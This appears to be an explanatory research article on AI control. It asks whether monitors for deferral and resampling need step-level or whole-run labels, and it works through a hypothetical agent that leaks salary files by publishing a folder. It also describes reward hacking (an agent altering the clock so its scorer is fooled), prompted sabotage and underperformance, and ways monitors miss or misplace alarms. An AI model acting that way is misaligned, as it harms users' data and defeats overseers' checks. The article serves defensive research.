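# Step labels and whole-trajectory labels in attack data for deferral and resampling

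## Agent trajectories, per-action intervention and the two kinds of label

Step labels and whole-trajectory labels are two ways of marking recorded runs of AI agents in which something harmful may have happened. A whole-trajectory label marks an entire run as attack or no attack, while step labels show which individual actions are part of the attack. Researchers use both to train and test monitors, which are models that read an agent's record and raise an alarm. The choice between them matters most when an alarm changes a single action and the rest of the run goes on, as in the safety measures called deferral and resampling.

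### The basic terms

An agent, in this sense, is a language model that works through a task by acting. It opens a file or runs a command, reads what comes back, and picks its next action. One action together with its result is a step, and the full record from the task to the last step is a trajectory. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives a compact formal version. Write $x$ for the task, $a_i$ for the $i$-th action and $o_i$ for the result. After $t$ steps the record is $\tau_t = ((a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_t,o_t))$, and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the task and that record:

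$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t).$$

The action is a random draw, so the same agent with the same record may do something else on a second try. (Resampling would be pointless otherwise.)

An action's prefix is everything before it in the trajectory. A monitor scores how suspicious or harmful the behaviour looks and flags whatever scores at or above a threshold. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of input to a monitor. One is a completed trajectory, which suits an audit after the fact. The other is the task, the prefix and one proposed action that has not run yet, and only this input leaves time to prevent anything. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) build a monitor that takes the second kind of input and has two thresholds. It blocks an action if its immediate-hazard score is too high, holds an action if its combined score, which also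 counts earlier warning signs, is too high, and lets the rest pass. They set both thresholds on safe runs, so in effect they decide beforehand how many false alarms to accept.

Writers use "trajectory-level" to describe both how much of a run a monitor reads and how finely its training data is labelled, but these are separate matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) uses the term in the first sense. After a long-running model took unwanted actions during internal use, the company paused access and then added what it calls trajectory-level monitoring. As OpenAI describes it, the monitor reads the whole run so far and can pause the session, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This does not imply that the monitor was trained on whole-trajectory labels.

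Deferral and resampling both take a flagged action and its prefix, and replace the action. In deferral, a weaker but trusted model chooses the replacement. In resampling, the replacement is picked from further samples drawn from the same agent at the same prefix. The run then continues from the replacement.

### One run under two kinds of label

Suppose a user asks an agent to prepare a quarterly report and share it with the finance team only. The agent takes ten steps.

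| Step | Action | Step label | Whole-trajectory label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files in the finance folder | harmless | |
| 2 | Opens the quarter's revenue figures | harmless | |
| 3 | Creates a report folder and a first draft | harmless | |
| 4 | Opens a salary file that the report does not need | disputed | |
| 5 | Copies the salary file into the report folder under a neutral name | disputed | |
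| 6 | Formats the charts | harmless | |
| 7 | Checks the totals | harmless | |
| 8 | Makes the folder public | harmful | |
| 9 | Sends the finance team the link | harmless | |
| 10 | Tells the user that the report is ready | harmless | |
| Whole run | | | attack |

Lin and colleagues motivate their monitor with nearly the same case, in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each operation looks routine by itself.

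A whole-trajectory label contains only the information in the last row. It is usually derived from the individual steps. In *AgentDoG* (2026), which trains monitors on agent safety data, a run counts as unsafe if any unsafe behaviour is observable at any point. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), on training agents that operate a computer, applies the same rule with an automatic detector. The detector checks for a forbidden event after every action, and one hit makes the entire trajectory unsafe. The detector therefore identifies where the hazard occurred, but the trajectory label doesn't record it.

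Going back from the run label to step labels is much harder, but only for attack runs. Under this rule, a harmless label means that all ten steps are harmless. An attack label means only that at least one step is harmful, which leaves $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ possible sets of harmful steps. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful mistakes by agents that nobody is attacking, includes both a run-level label, $y \in \{0,1\}$, and a list of risky steps with a risk type for each. The list is empty whenever $y=0$. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe tool use, has a verdict for each run and risk categories for unsafe runs, but no step labels. Such a record could show that the report run leaked confidential data, but not that the leak happened at step 8.

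There is a reasonable case for marking each run as a whole. *BraveGuard* (2026) does so because the safety of an action may depend on earlier file access, later network behaviour or the state of the environment. Step 5 is a good example, since the harm in copying a file depends on who will be able to open the folder later. This dependence also explains the two disputed entries in the table. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), which marks steps in malicious command-line runs, argues that calling every step harmful confuses the intent behind the task with the harm in the action, while calling the preparation harmless understates its risk. It marks the steps that directly carry out the attack. Other definitions would mark step 4 or step 5, and researchers disagree about which to use. The arithmetic below uses the narrow definition and marks only step 8.

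Both kinds of label exist in public data, though seldom for deliberate sabotage. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper on detecting agents that outsiders have hijacked through planted instructions, lists ATBench and AgentDoG among the resources that label complete runs. Some of those that label steps locate ordinary mistakes or failures in teams of agents. The closest to sabotage is the dataset in *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), which contains 9,429 runs of coding agents and marks the first rogue step. The researchers staged the rogue behaviour by prompting GPT-4o and Claude 3 to write the runs from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns.

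### What deferral needs from a score

Let $H(s,a)$ be the probability that the salaries end up public if the agent executes action $a$ at prefix $s$ and then continues as normal. This is the action value from reinforcement learning, with harm in place of reward. In the usual definitions, given in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking $a$ at $s$, the state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ before the agent chooses an action, and the advantage is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

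Deferral swaps the agent's action $a_t$ for the trusted model's action $b_t$. What it gains at step $t$ is therefore

$$G_t = H(s_t,a_t) - H(s_t,b_t),$$

and what it pays is some loss of quality, because the trusted model is weaker. If every deferral costs about the same and the budget allows $K$ of them, the best use of the budget is the $K$ steps with the largest $G_t$. (This treats the steps as independent. They aren't, quite: with the salary file gone from the folder, step 8 would expose only the report.)

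An example with invented numbers shows how far $G$ can differ from plain suspicion. If the run ends with public salaries seven times in ten once the salary file is in the folder, then $H$ is 0.7 at step 5 and stays there through steps 6 and 7, which don't change the odds. It rises to 1 at step 8 and remains 1 at steps 9 and 10 because the leak has already happened. If the trusted model takes step 6 instead, it also formats charts, only less well, so $G_6 = 0$. If it takes step 8, it shares the folder with the finance team, which leaves perhaps a 0.1 chance that the agent publishes the folder afterwards, so $G_8 = 0.9$. At steps 9 and 10, deferring gains nothing. A monitor whose score tracked $H$ exactly would predict very well whether the run would end badly, but with a threshold of 0.65 it would defer every step from 5 to 10.

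Deferral has to compare steps across a run before the run ends. At step 6, no one knows yet whether step 8 will score higher, so the threshold has to be fixed in advance. That works only if a score of 0.7 means roughly the same thing at step 2 of one run and at step 40 of another.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set a deferral threshold in a setting with no saboteur. Its agent plays text-based household and grid-world games with a small, cheap model and hands a step to a large, expensive one when the small model's uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The researchers took 100 recorded runs with 2,411 steps, tried each observed uncertainty value as the threshold, and kept the one whose average number of handovers per run came closest to a target $K$. Handing over about 15 per cent of decisions could match the large model working alone. *ReDAct* defers to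 the stronger model, at a cost in money, whereas the deferral that matters here is to a weaker model, and uncertainty does not measure malice. The method of choosing a threshold still applies, as does a problem the paper reports. Once the second model has acted, the scores at later steps shift, so the actual number of handovers drifts a little from the target.

Their baseline defers each step at random, with probability $K$ divided by the average length of a run. In the ten-step example with $K=1$, it defers step 8 one time in ten. A monitor that perfectly separates attacks from honest runs could still do no better than this baseline if its scores within an attack were in random order.

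### What resampling needs from a score

Resampling instead requires the monitor to identify the least harmful of several actions proposed after the same prefix. Before step 8, the agent might propose making the folder public, sharing it with the finance group, or asking the user who should have access. Only the ranking of these proposals by $H(s_8,\cdot)$ matters.

Work on making agents more capable already uses this set-up. Bhandari and colleagues had one model propose four or eight actions at every turn and a second model select the one to run. On long terminal tasks this raised accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) compares this approach with choosing among complete runs. In its step-level baseline, the agent draws three candidate actions from the same history and the verifier chooses one to execute, while in its trajectory-level baseline, the agent completes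 the task three times and the verifier picks the best result. In the report folder example, choosing among complete runs comes too late, at least on a real file system, because a rejected run may already have published the salaries.

A score can work for one of these uses and fail at the other. If we add a number that depends only on the prefix to any monitor's scores, the order of the candidates at each prefix stays the same, so resampling makes the same choice as before. But the order of scores across the run can change completely. The same applies to reward models, which learn from people's choices between two answers to one prompt. The standard model of such choices uses only the difference between the two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that shifting both scores by the same prompt-dependent constant therefore leaves the predicted choice unchanged. *ResponseRank*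 (2025) draws the practical conclusion that a dataset with comparisons only within a domain gives no grounds for comparing scores between domains.

In the report run, a monitor trained only on same-prefix comparisons might give 0.8 to every way of formatting the charts at step 6, and at step 8 give 0.6 to publishing the folder and 0.1 to sharing it with the team. It ranks the two actions at step 8 correctly, but with a threshold of 0.7 it would flag step 6 and let the folder be published at step 8. Resampling also begins with a flag, so it needs a monitor that can both rank actions within a step and score them comparably across steps, unless the agent draws several candidates at every step, which takes more compute.

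A monitor can also fail in the opposite way, by basing its score only on the prefix. Suppose it gives 0.9 to any action the agent proposes at step 8, because by then a renamed salary file is in a folder that is about to be sent out. Deferral would work well with that score, but resampling would produce three candidates that all score 0.9, with no basis for choosing among them.

The closest evidence on how often the comparison matters comes from robots. In *DiVeR*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew several actions at each state of a robot's run and measured how far they spread. The candidates were nearly identical while the arm moved through free space, but they spread apart at a few moments, such as just before a grasp. In 500 simulated runs, those moments were rare and clustered. *SafeBranch* (2026), which studies agents that plan household actions, uses the same idea to define a safety-critical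 step as one where the history allows both a safe and an unsafe action that serve the task, and the choice between them determines whether the run is safe. Office agents may behave differently, but the report run follows the same pattern. A second draw at step 6 gives another way to format charts, while a second draw at step 8 may give a harmless folder setting.

Resampling may also produce the same harmful action. If publishing leads to the leak with certainty, every alternative leaves a risk of 0.1, and the overall risk before the choice is 0.7, then the agent publishes in two-thirds of draws. Three new draws would all be harmful with probability $(2/3)^3$, about 0.3, and in that case choosing among them by score could not avoid publishing, however good the score.

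### One action per prefix

A recorded run contains only the action the agent took at each prefix, not the alternatives. Bhandari and colleagues define the state as the instructions and the task followed by every earlier action and result, so two runs share a prefix only if they have been identical up to that point. Repeated runs of one task share the empty record before step 1, but they are very unlikely to still share a prefix by step 8.

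Ordinary attack data therefore lack the comparison that resampling depends on, between a harmful action and a harmless one at the same prefix. Step labels don't supply this comparison. They give each of the ten pairs of prefix and action its own label, instead of one label for the whole trajectory, but the data still contain no harmless alternative to the harmful action at step 8. The monitor that reacts only to the prefix could fit every step label in such a dataset and score perfectly on a held-out part of it, because no prefix comes with a second action that the monitor could misjudge.

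A monitor trained on ordinary step labels may still be able to compare candidates. It may have seen agents publish folders in some runs and share them properly in others, and a capable language model may apply what it learned to a new prefix. But this relies on generalisation, since the data provide neither direct training in the comparison nor a test of it. Zheng and colleagues likewise argue that existing step-level data rarely provide safe and unsafe actions at the same decision point, so they generate matched pairs.

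*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor by having it judge the same recorded action several times and rewarding the better verdicts. Although this compares responses at the same prefix, the responses are the monitor's, and the agent still has only one action at each prefix.

### A flag on the wrong step

Suppose a monitor scores step 6 at 0.8, step 8 at 0.7 and everything else below 0.5, and the threshold is 0.75. Judged by the whole-trajectory label, the monitor is correct, because the run is an attack and the monitor flagged it. But under deferral, the trusted model takes over only at step 6, where it formats the charts a little worse than the agent would have, and step 8 still makes the folder public. Resampling at step 6 would change the charts but not prevent the leak. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would catch step 8, but it would mean deferring twice, and needless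 deferrals like the one at step 6 accumulate in longer runs.

The same flag would have been a success for a monitor that pauses the session. A pause at step 6 holds back every later step, including step 8, so an alarm two steps early delays the run but prevents the harm. A deferral changes one action and lets the run continue. Per-action protocols therefore need more precise scores than an emergency stop does, and results for monitors that stop runs do not transfer to them unchanged.

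Those results show that a monitor can catch a rogue run without flagging it at the right step. Felicia and colleagues tested a guard made of 847 hand-written rules that caught 86 per cent of rogue runs. More than three-quarters of its alerts came on harmless code before the first rogue step, where an emergency stop would have ended legitimate work and a deferral would have replaced a harmless action. Flags can also come too late. Across five agent-safety benchmarks, Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, a general content filter, flagged 43.7 per cent of the unsafe runs but only 24.4 per cent by the last action at which intervention could still prevent the harm. In the report run, a late flag would fall on step 9, and the trusted model would write the email to the finance team when the salaries were already public.

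## What a monitor can learn from whole-trajectory labels alone

Whole-trajectory labels are easier to produce than step labels. A task checker can often detect that a run failed, and someone who reads the finished record can often tell that it did harm. Finding the action responsible takes longer, and people disagree about it more. From enough whole-trajectory labels, a monitor can learn to some extent which actions matter.

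### Copying the label to every step

The crude method copies each run's label to all of its steps. This introduces no error in harmless runs, because a harmless label covers every step. In attack runs, the fewer steps are harmful, the more of the copied labels are wrong. *HINTBench*, a benchmark of agents' harmful mistakes, has 978 risky steps in 430 risky runs, or about 2.3 per run, and a run has roughly 24 steps. Copying would therefore label about 10,300 steps as risky, and about nine in ten of those labels would be wrong.

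A monitor can learn to separate harmful actions from ordinary ones even when each step's label is copied from its whole run. Suppose the monitor scores single actions without their prefixes, and the data contain one harmless run of 24 steps for each risky one. Ordinary actions appear 24 times in each harmless run and about 21.7 times in each risky run, so copying marks ordinary actions as harmful about 47 per cent of the time and truly harmful actions every time. A monitor that learns these frequencies gives ordinary actions a score of 0.47 and harmful ones a score of 1, and any threshold in between separates them. This works only if the ordinary actions in risky runs look like ordinary actions elsewhere and harmful actions never appear in harmless runs.

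Because monitors for deferral and resampling also read the prefix, a monitor trained on copied labels converges, with enough data, on the share of attack runs among all runs that contain a given prefix and action. If all the runs come from one agent, and the label records whether the salaries in the earlier example became public, this share equals $H(s,a)$, the probability of the leak once the agent takes action $a$ at prefix $s$. Copied labels are therefore correct labels for learning $H$, and are wrong only when used to mark whether a particular step carries the sabotage.

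In the report run, $H$ was 0.7 at steps 5 to 7 and 1 from step 8 onward, so a monitor with that score would defer steps that format charts. Looking for sudden rises in the score helps a little, because it picks out the right steps, 5 and 8, but it can rank them in the wrong order. If the risk was 0.1 before step 5, the score rises by 0.6 there and by only 0.3 at step 8, since the agent was already likely to publish the folder. But if the trusted model's action would leave a risk of 0.1 at either step, deferral would lower the risk by 0.6 at step 5 and by 0.9 at step 8.

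Resampling requires ranking actions by $H$ at a single prefix, so in principle copied labels train a monitor for the right quantity. But the data contain only one recorded action per prefix, and most actions barely change the odds, so a monitor that scores only the prefix loses accuracy at only a few steps.

### Pooling the steps of a run

Multiple-instance learning avoids the false labels. It treats a run as a bag of steps and assumes only that an attack run has at least one harmful step and a harmless run has none. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, give the standard definition. Every item in the bag has a hidden label $y_t \in \{0,1\}$, the learner sees only the bag's label $Y$, and

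$$Y = \max_t \, y_t .$$

A model can classify bags well and still misjudge the items inside them, and deferral depends on judging the items correctly. The definition also treats the items as independent and unordered, but the steps of an agent's run are ordered and depend on one another.

To train on such labels, the monitor gives each step a score $\ell_t$, a pooling rule combines these into one score $\tilde\ell$ for the run, and the training loss compares that score with $Y$. Max pooling takes the highest step score. Log-sum-exp pooling is a smooth version of it:

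$$\tilde\ell = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_t e^{\lambda \ell_t}.$$

If the monitor turns $\tilde\ell$ into a probability $\sigma(\tilde\ell)$ with the usual logistic function and trains with cross-entropy, the gradient for each step is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_t} = \big(\sigma(\tilde\ell)-Y\big)\,w_t, \qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\lambda \ell_t}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda \ell_j}}.$$

The bracketed term is the error on the whole run, and the weights $w_t$ divide it among the steps. For a run of three steps with scores 2, 0 and 0, the shares are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 when $\lambda=1$. When $\lambda=6$, the first step gets almost all of the error, as it would under max pooling.

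The monitor learns which step is harmful largely from harmless runs. With $\lambda=1$, the three scores above pool to 2.24, which corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of attack. If the run is an attack, the error is only 0.1 and the scores hardly move. If it is harmless, the error is 0.9 and training sharply lowers the first step's score. An action such as formatting charts occurs in both kinds of run, so harmless runs bring its score back down whenever it climbs. Publishing a confidential folder ends up with the high score because it occurs only in attacks, and training on harmless runs therefore never lowers it.

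Early in training all scores are close together, and a high $\lambda$ can give one step most of the credit before there is any basis for choosing it. With scores of 0.2, 0 and 0, the first step's share is 0.62 at $\lambda=6$ and 0.38 at $\lambda=1$. The larger share widens that step's lead, and if the choice is wrong, only a harmless run with the same kind of step can correct it. A low $\lambda$ spreads the credit more evenly but raises the pooled probability of harm for long runs. If each of 24 steps has a score of −3, or about a 5 per cent chance of harm, the pooled probability is 54 per cent at $\lambda=1$ and 8 per cent at $\lambda=6$.

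Another option is to add up the step scores. Burnwal and colleagues do this to learn a cost for each action in simulated control tasks, using a few runs known to break safety constraints and many runs of unknown quality. They group whole runs, rather than steps, into bags. A bag's score is the discounted sum of action costs in each run, averaged over the runs in the bag. They train the cost function to score bags of known violations higher than bags drawn from the unlabelled pool. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pool is safe, a bag of $K$ runs drawn from it contains at least one safe run with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^K$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $K=20$ that is 88 per cent, so the comparison is usually correct even when most of the pool is unsafe.

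Adding up step scores gives every step the same share of the credit, apart from the discount, whatever its current score. As with copying, any information about location has to come from contrasts between runs. Adding also suits harm that builds up better than harm done by one action. For example, a run with one step at 0.9 and 23 at 0.05 totals 2.05, which is less than the 2.4 for a run of 24 mildly odd steps at 0.1. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes the same mismatch for chains of reasoning. If each of 100 steps is right with probability 0.99, the expected number of right steps is 99, but the whole chain is right only 37 per cent of the time.

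### Steps that always occur together

Elimination fails when no run in the data rules out any of the candidate steps. Suppose that in every attack the agent copies the salary file under a neutral name and later publishes the folder, and that neither action occurs in any harmless run. One monitor scores the copying 3 and the publishing −3, and another does the reverse. Max pooling gives both monitors 3 for every attack run, and log-sum-exp pooling and a plain sum also give them equal scores. The monitors therefore have the same loss on every run in the dataset, and more runs of the same kind won't distinguish them. A harmless run in which someone copies a file under a neutral name would distinguish them, as would an attack in which the agent publishes the folder without copying the file.

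The companion step may look harmless. It could be a directory listing that the attack script always begins with, or a phrase that a model uses only under an attack prompt. Staged attacks seem especially prone to this problem, because a generator with a fixed set of patterns is likely to repeat the preliminary steps along with the harmful action.

For a monitor that reads prefixes, the last step of every attack run is such a companion, because its prefix contains the rest of the run. A monitor could ignore every earlier step, judge the whole run at the last one, and fit the run labels as well as any other monitor. In the report run, it would give its one high score to step 10, where the agent tells the user that the report is ready. Training on harmless runs doesn't prevent this, since their final steps have harmless prefixes. To rule it out, a designer has to restrict what the monitor sees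 at each step, penalize late alarms, or get some labels that show where the harm is. Restricting what the monitor sees can make it miss harm, because some actions are harmful only given what came before.

### A direct comparison on a robot arm

Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, ran an experiment close to the ideal one, though it studied robot errors rather than sabotage. They trained small classifiers to decide when a robot arm should ask a person for help. A control model turned camera images and an instruction into short bursts of movement, each of which counted as a step. The classifier took four measures of the model's uncertainty about each token it generated, such as the entropy of its prediction, and produced a help score for the step.

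For the step labels, an annotator marked a step as needing help if the movement did not contribute to the task. For the episode labels, the researchers recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded, and they trained on these labels with log-sum-exp pooling at $\lambda=6$. The arm did four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink. It made 160 attempts under familiar conditions and 469 with objects moved or replaced. The researchers tested each classifier against both kinds of label with tenfold cross-validation. The table gives mean F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of positives that the classifier flags).

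| Attempts used | Tested on step labels: trained on steps | Tested on step labels: trained on episodes | Tested on episode labels: trained on steps | Tested on episode labels: trained on episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 0.782 | 0.288 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Changed conditions | 0.532 | 0.167 | 0.821 | 0.686 |
| Both combined | 0.731 | 0.326 | 0.797 | 0.796 |

Under familiar conditions, a test on whole-trajectory labels would show no difference between the two classifiers. Step labels are needed to see that one of them is much worse at marking the steps that need help. This is worrying for anyone who evaluates a monitor with whole-trajectory labels and then uses it for deferral.

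The gap between 0.782 and 0.288, however, overstates how badly episode labels locate trouble. On steps, the episode-trained classifier had a precision of 0.853, slightly higher than the step-trained classifier's 0.800, but its recall was 0.185 against 0.784. The steps it flagged were usually right, but it flagged very few. This is roughly what its training rewards, since one high-scoring step is enough to predict that an attempt will fail and pooling therefore provides little pressure to find the others. That might be enough for a protocol with a budget of one or two deferrals per run. A better test would compare the classifiers when both flag the same number of steps, which an F1 score at a single threshold does not do.

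Timing is a more serious objection. In failed attempts, the step-trained classifier first asked for help at step 5.6 on average, and the episode-trained one at step 7.9. Karli and colleagues also found that episode-trained classifiers sometimes reacted only after the task had stalled. They did interrupt successful attempts less often, asking for help at 0.8 per cent of steps, against 4.7 per cent for step-trained classifiers. A stalled robot can still get help, but if a monitor reacts two steps after a folder is made public, someone may already have copied the contents.

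The numbers may not carry over to sabotage. The episode-trained classifier had about 500,000 parameters against 300,000 for the other, so the label was not the only difference. The step labels record a judgement about progress, which the researchers acknowledge is subjective. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that a little over a quarter of steps had a help label, whereas an attack may have one harmful step in 24. A run label gives more information about each step when positives are more common, so sabotage is probably a harder case.

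### Locating agents' errors without step labels

Work on failed agent runs offers some evidence closer to software. Who&When, a common test, contains failed runs by teams of language-model agents, with the decisive step marked in each. One part has 126 runs of at most ten turns, and the other has 58 runs from a hand-built team, averaging 52 turns.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) use only failed runs in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*. With no successful runs for comparison, they cannot use elimination, so they rely on the fact that most steps are ordinary even in a failed run. An open language model processes each step together with what came before, and its internal activations give a vector for the step. The researchers use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which these vectors vary, then choose a band of those directions. A step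 that projects weakly onto the band is unusual and gets a high score.

Such a score is predictably biased toward the steps after a mistake, because the error messages and retries that follow often look worse than the mistake itself. The second stage of the method, called SOAP, therefore measures the language model's attention to each earlier step when it reads a later one. It then adds a weighted average of the later scores to each step's score, so an early step's score rises when the model attends to it while reading suspicious later steps.

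The results below are the percentages of test runs in which the top-scoring step was the decisive one. They all come from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues and use the same nine-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Trained on step labels | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | no | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| StepFinder | yes | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Simple classifier on a few labelled runs | yes | 43.9 | 20.7 |
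| ErrorProbe (prompted model) | no | 39.7 | 21.8 |
| SOAP with random directions | no | 33.3 | 25.3 |
| SOAP, first stage only | no | 39.2 | 33.3 |
| SOAP | no | 47.6 | 34.5 |

On its face this is a defeat for step labels, but the comparison is kinder to SOAP than the table suggests. StepFinder learned from other failure data and had to work with an encoder it was not designed for. The simple classifier had only about 25 labelled short runs and 12 long ones, and on the short runs it still came within four points. SOAP used those same labelled runs to choose its settings, including the layer, the band of directions and the strength of the second stage. So it is free of step labels in training but not in tuning. The row with random directions is the most telling. There the researchers threw away everything the method had learned from failed runs, chose the settings again, and kept 33.3 of the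 47.6 points. (The test sets are also small: one run is worth 1.6 points in the short set and 3.4 in the long one.)

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need no labelled agent runs to compute their score. They compare two versions of one language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before reinforcement learning and $\pi^*$ from after it, and score an action by how much more likely the training made it:

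$$A(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

They prove that for a model trained to the optimum, this ratio, scaled by a constant $\beta$, equals the advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The advantage leaves out how good or bad the situation already was, so its values are in principle comparable between steps, as a deferral threshold requires. The researchers take the lowest-scoring step as the error. They report accuracy that rivals AgenTracer (2025) on the long Who&When runs, but don't claim this for the short ones. AgenTracer was trained specifically to locate such errors, using runs with known error steps.

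This is impressive for a score that needs no training, but Oh and colleagues chose the best-performing way of combining token scores separately for each task. The score also relies on the exact checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, which developers seldom publish. In a puzzle game where the researchers had that checkpoint, using the score to choose among 128 runs yielded a successful one for every test case, while using a substitute checkpoint beat random choice by only 4.1 points.

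SOAP and the advantage score are both meant to find where a task starts to go wrong. In the report run, the task succeeds and the finance team gets its report. Publishing the folder may look like progress because it makes the report easier to share, so it is unclear whether either score would pick out step 8. SOAP's second stage also needs the later steps, so it works only on finished runs. Its first stage uses no steps after the current one and could run live, but it would score about eight points lower on the short runs and one point lower on the long ones.

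### How much an outcome reveals, in theory

Emadi compares three kinds of supervision. Outcome supervision gives the learner complete runs and a mark for the final result. Process supervision also marks whether each step was valid, and partial supervision does so only for every $k$-th step. In all three, the learner sees what happened at every step, and only the marks on the steps differ.

The main result is that a final outcome carries less and less information about a step the further back it lies. The information shrinks as $\eta^{T-t}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\eta<1$ measures how much of the difference between a good and a bad past survives each further step. Beyond a critical horizon, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with distance. Emadi works through a factory line with 10,000 test wafers, a signal strength $\Delta^2$ of 0.2 and $\eta=0.85$, and gets a horizon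 of about 47 stages. With $\eta=0.90$ it is 72. Both figures match

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs. With 1,000 runs and $\eta=0.85$ the formula gives 33. Repeating the same task helps less than one might hope, because correlated repeats with a correlation of $\rho$ are worth at most $1/\rho$ independent ones. Partial supervision helps more, since every checkpoint restarts the decay. Evenly spaced checkpoints are best if all steps blur the signal equally, but their number has to grow nearly in proportion to the length of the run.

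According to Emadi's summary, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that outcome and process supervision are polynomially equivalent in standard reinforcement learning when concentrability is bounded. Concentrability measures how much more often a situation comes up in the behaviour being learned about than in the data. If the data cover the relevant situations reasonably well, learning from outcomes needs more runs, but only by a factor that is polynomial in the run's length. This result is compatible with Emadi's, despite seeming to be the opposite, because concentrability grows exponentially with length in Emadi's setting.

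Whether Emadi's bound applies to attack data depends on what the run label records. If a reader marks a run as an attack because some step was harmful, a harmful third step produces an attack label whatever follows. A run without that step can still get an attack label for another reason, which makes the label less informative about the third step. If the chance of this is 1 per cent per step, 67 per cent of the difference in the chance of an attack label between runs with and without the harmful third step remains after 40 further steps, compared with 0.15 per cent when $\eta=0.85$. Decay is a much greater danger when the label records a final state, such as whether the salaries were public at the end. A determined saboteur makes this worse because it can reach the same end from many early positions, so the outcome reveals little about which early step mattered.

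Emadi also assumes that all runs come from one fixed policy and that a summary of the current state is enough to predict the next state. Attack datasets often mix models and prompts, and an agent's hidden plan may not show in any summary of its files and permissions. The formula therefore can't be used to calculate a horizon for agent runs, but these departures from its assumptions don't solve the problem with outcome labels.

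The coverage assumption behind the optimistic result looks even more doubtful. If copying and publishing always occur together, the data doesn't cover cases where only one occurs. Deferral then creates those cases, because it replaces one action and the agent continues from a record unlike any in the data. Reinforcement learning also has an easier goal. A policy that avoids both copying and publishing is safe even if no one learns which caused the leak, while deferral has to use its budget on one of them. And even if the two kinds of label are equivalent up to a polynomial factor, that factor can be too large for real datasets. If it were the square of the length, 24 steps would mean 576 times as many runs.

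### MALT, a public dataset with labels on runs

MALT, a dataset from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is an example of data with whole-trajectory labels. It contains 10,919 records of agents from 21 models working on software and research tasks, and 7,179 of the records are public. METR labelled whole runs, and a run can have several labels, such as ignoring the task's instructions, giving up early or hardcoding a solution. A label applies if the agent attempted the behaviour, whether or not it succeeded. There are few natural cases, including 103 of reward hacking, in which a model tries to get around the task's constraints. In another 1,505 runs, models were prompted to underperform or sabotage the task.

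A multiple-instance monitor would depend heavily on the harmless runs, and their labels are MALT's main weakness for this purpose. People reviewed 1,014 of these runs. METR presumes the other 8,229 are harmless and estimates that 6 per cent of those labels are wrong. Training on the roughly 490 mislabelled runs, several times the number of natural cases of reward hacking, would teach the monitor to give lower scores to behaviour it ought to find. METR reports its own monitoring results only on the reviewed runs. Training only on those runs would also be sensible, though it would exclude most of the harmless data.

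METR's runs have the companion problem too. The prompted models often mentioned in their reasoning that someone had told them to sabotage the task, so METR had another model rewrite those passages. It put the reasoning from all runs through the same editor so that signs of editing would not identify the prompted runs. But all the runs prompted to underperform or sabotage come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the harmless runs come from many models. A monitor trained on these run labels could gain accuracy at every step by recognising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's style.

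Labels on whole runs are enough for METR's purpose, which is to check whether an evaluation was compromised. Its best prompted monitor caught 87 per cent of reward-hacking runs and 78 per cent of underperforming ones while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of harmless runs. These figures don't measure whether the monitor reacted to the right action. In one run, an agent had to make a program faster and instead changed the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. o4-mini, which monitored that run, scored it 0. If it had scored the run 10 because of a harmless line elsewhere in the code, METR's test would have counted a correct detection.

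## Definitions of the step that carries the sabotage

In the run where an agent tampered with the clock, a step label would show whether an alarm fell on the right action. But a labeller first needs a rule for choosing that action, and the published rules disagree. The five that cover the main options come from work on phone assistants, command-line agents with malicious tasks, unsafe tool use, and teams of agents that fail at ordinary tasks. Nobody wrote them for an agent that deliberately sabotages a legitimate task, so some need adjusting before they fit the report run.

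### Rules about the harm in an action

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, label single actions of agents that operate a mobile phone. Their benchmark contains 150 harmful tasks, divided equally among harmful requests from users, on-screen text that tries to redirect the agent, and the agent's own mistakes. An action gets the label 1 if executing it "would violate the frozen user goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome", and 0 otherwise. "Frozen" means that the labeller takes the goal from the user at the start and treats later text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction. The labeller may use only that goal $g$, the screenshot $x_t$, a structured description of the screen $u_t$ and the proposed action $\hat a_t$, so the label has the form

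$$\ell_t = f(g, x_t, u_t, \hat a_t) \in \{0,1\}.$$

Nothing that happens after step $t$ may affect it.

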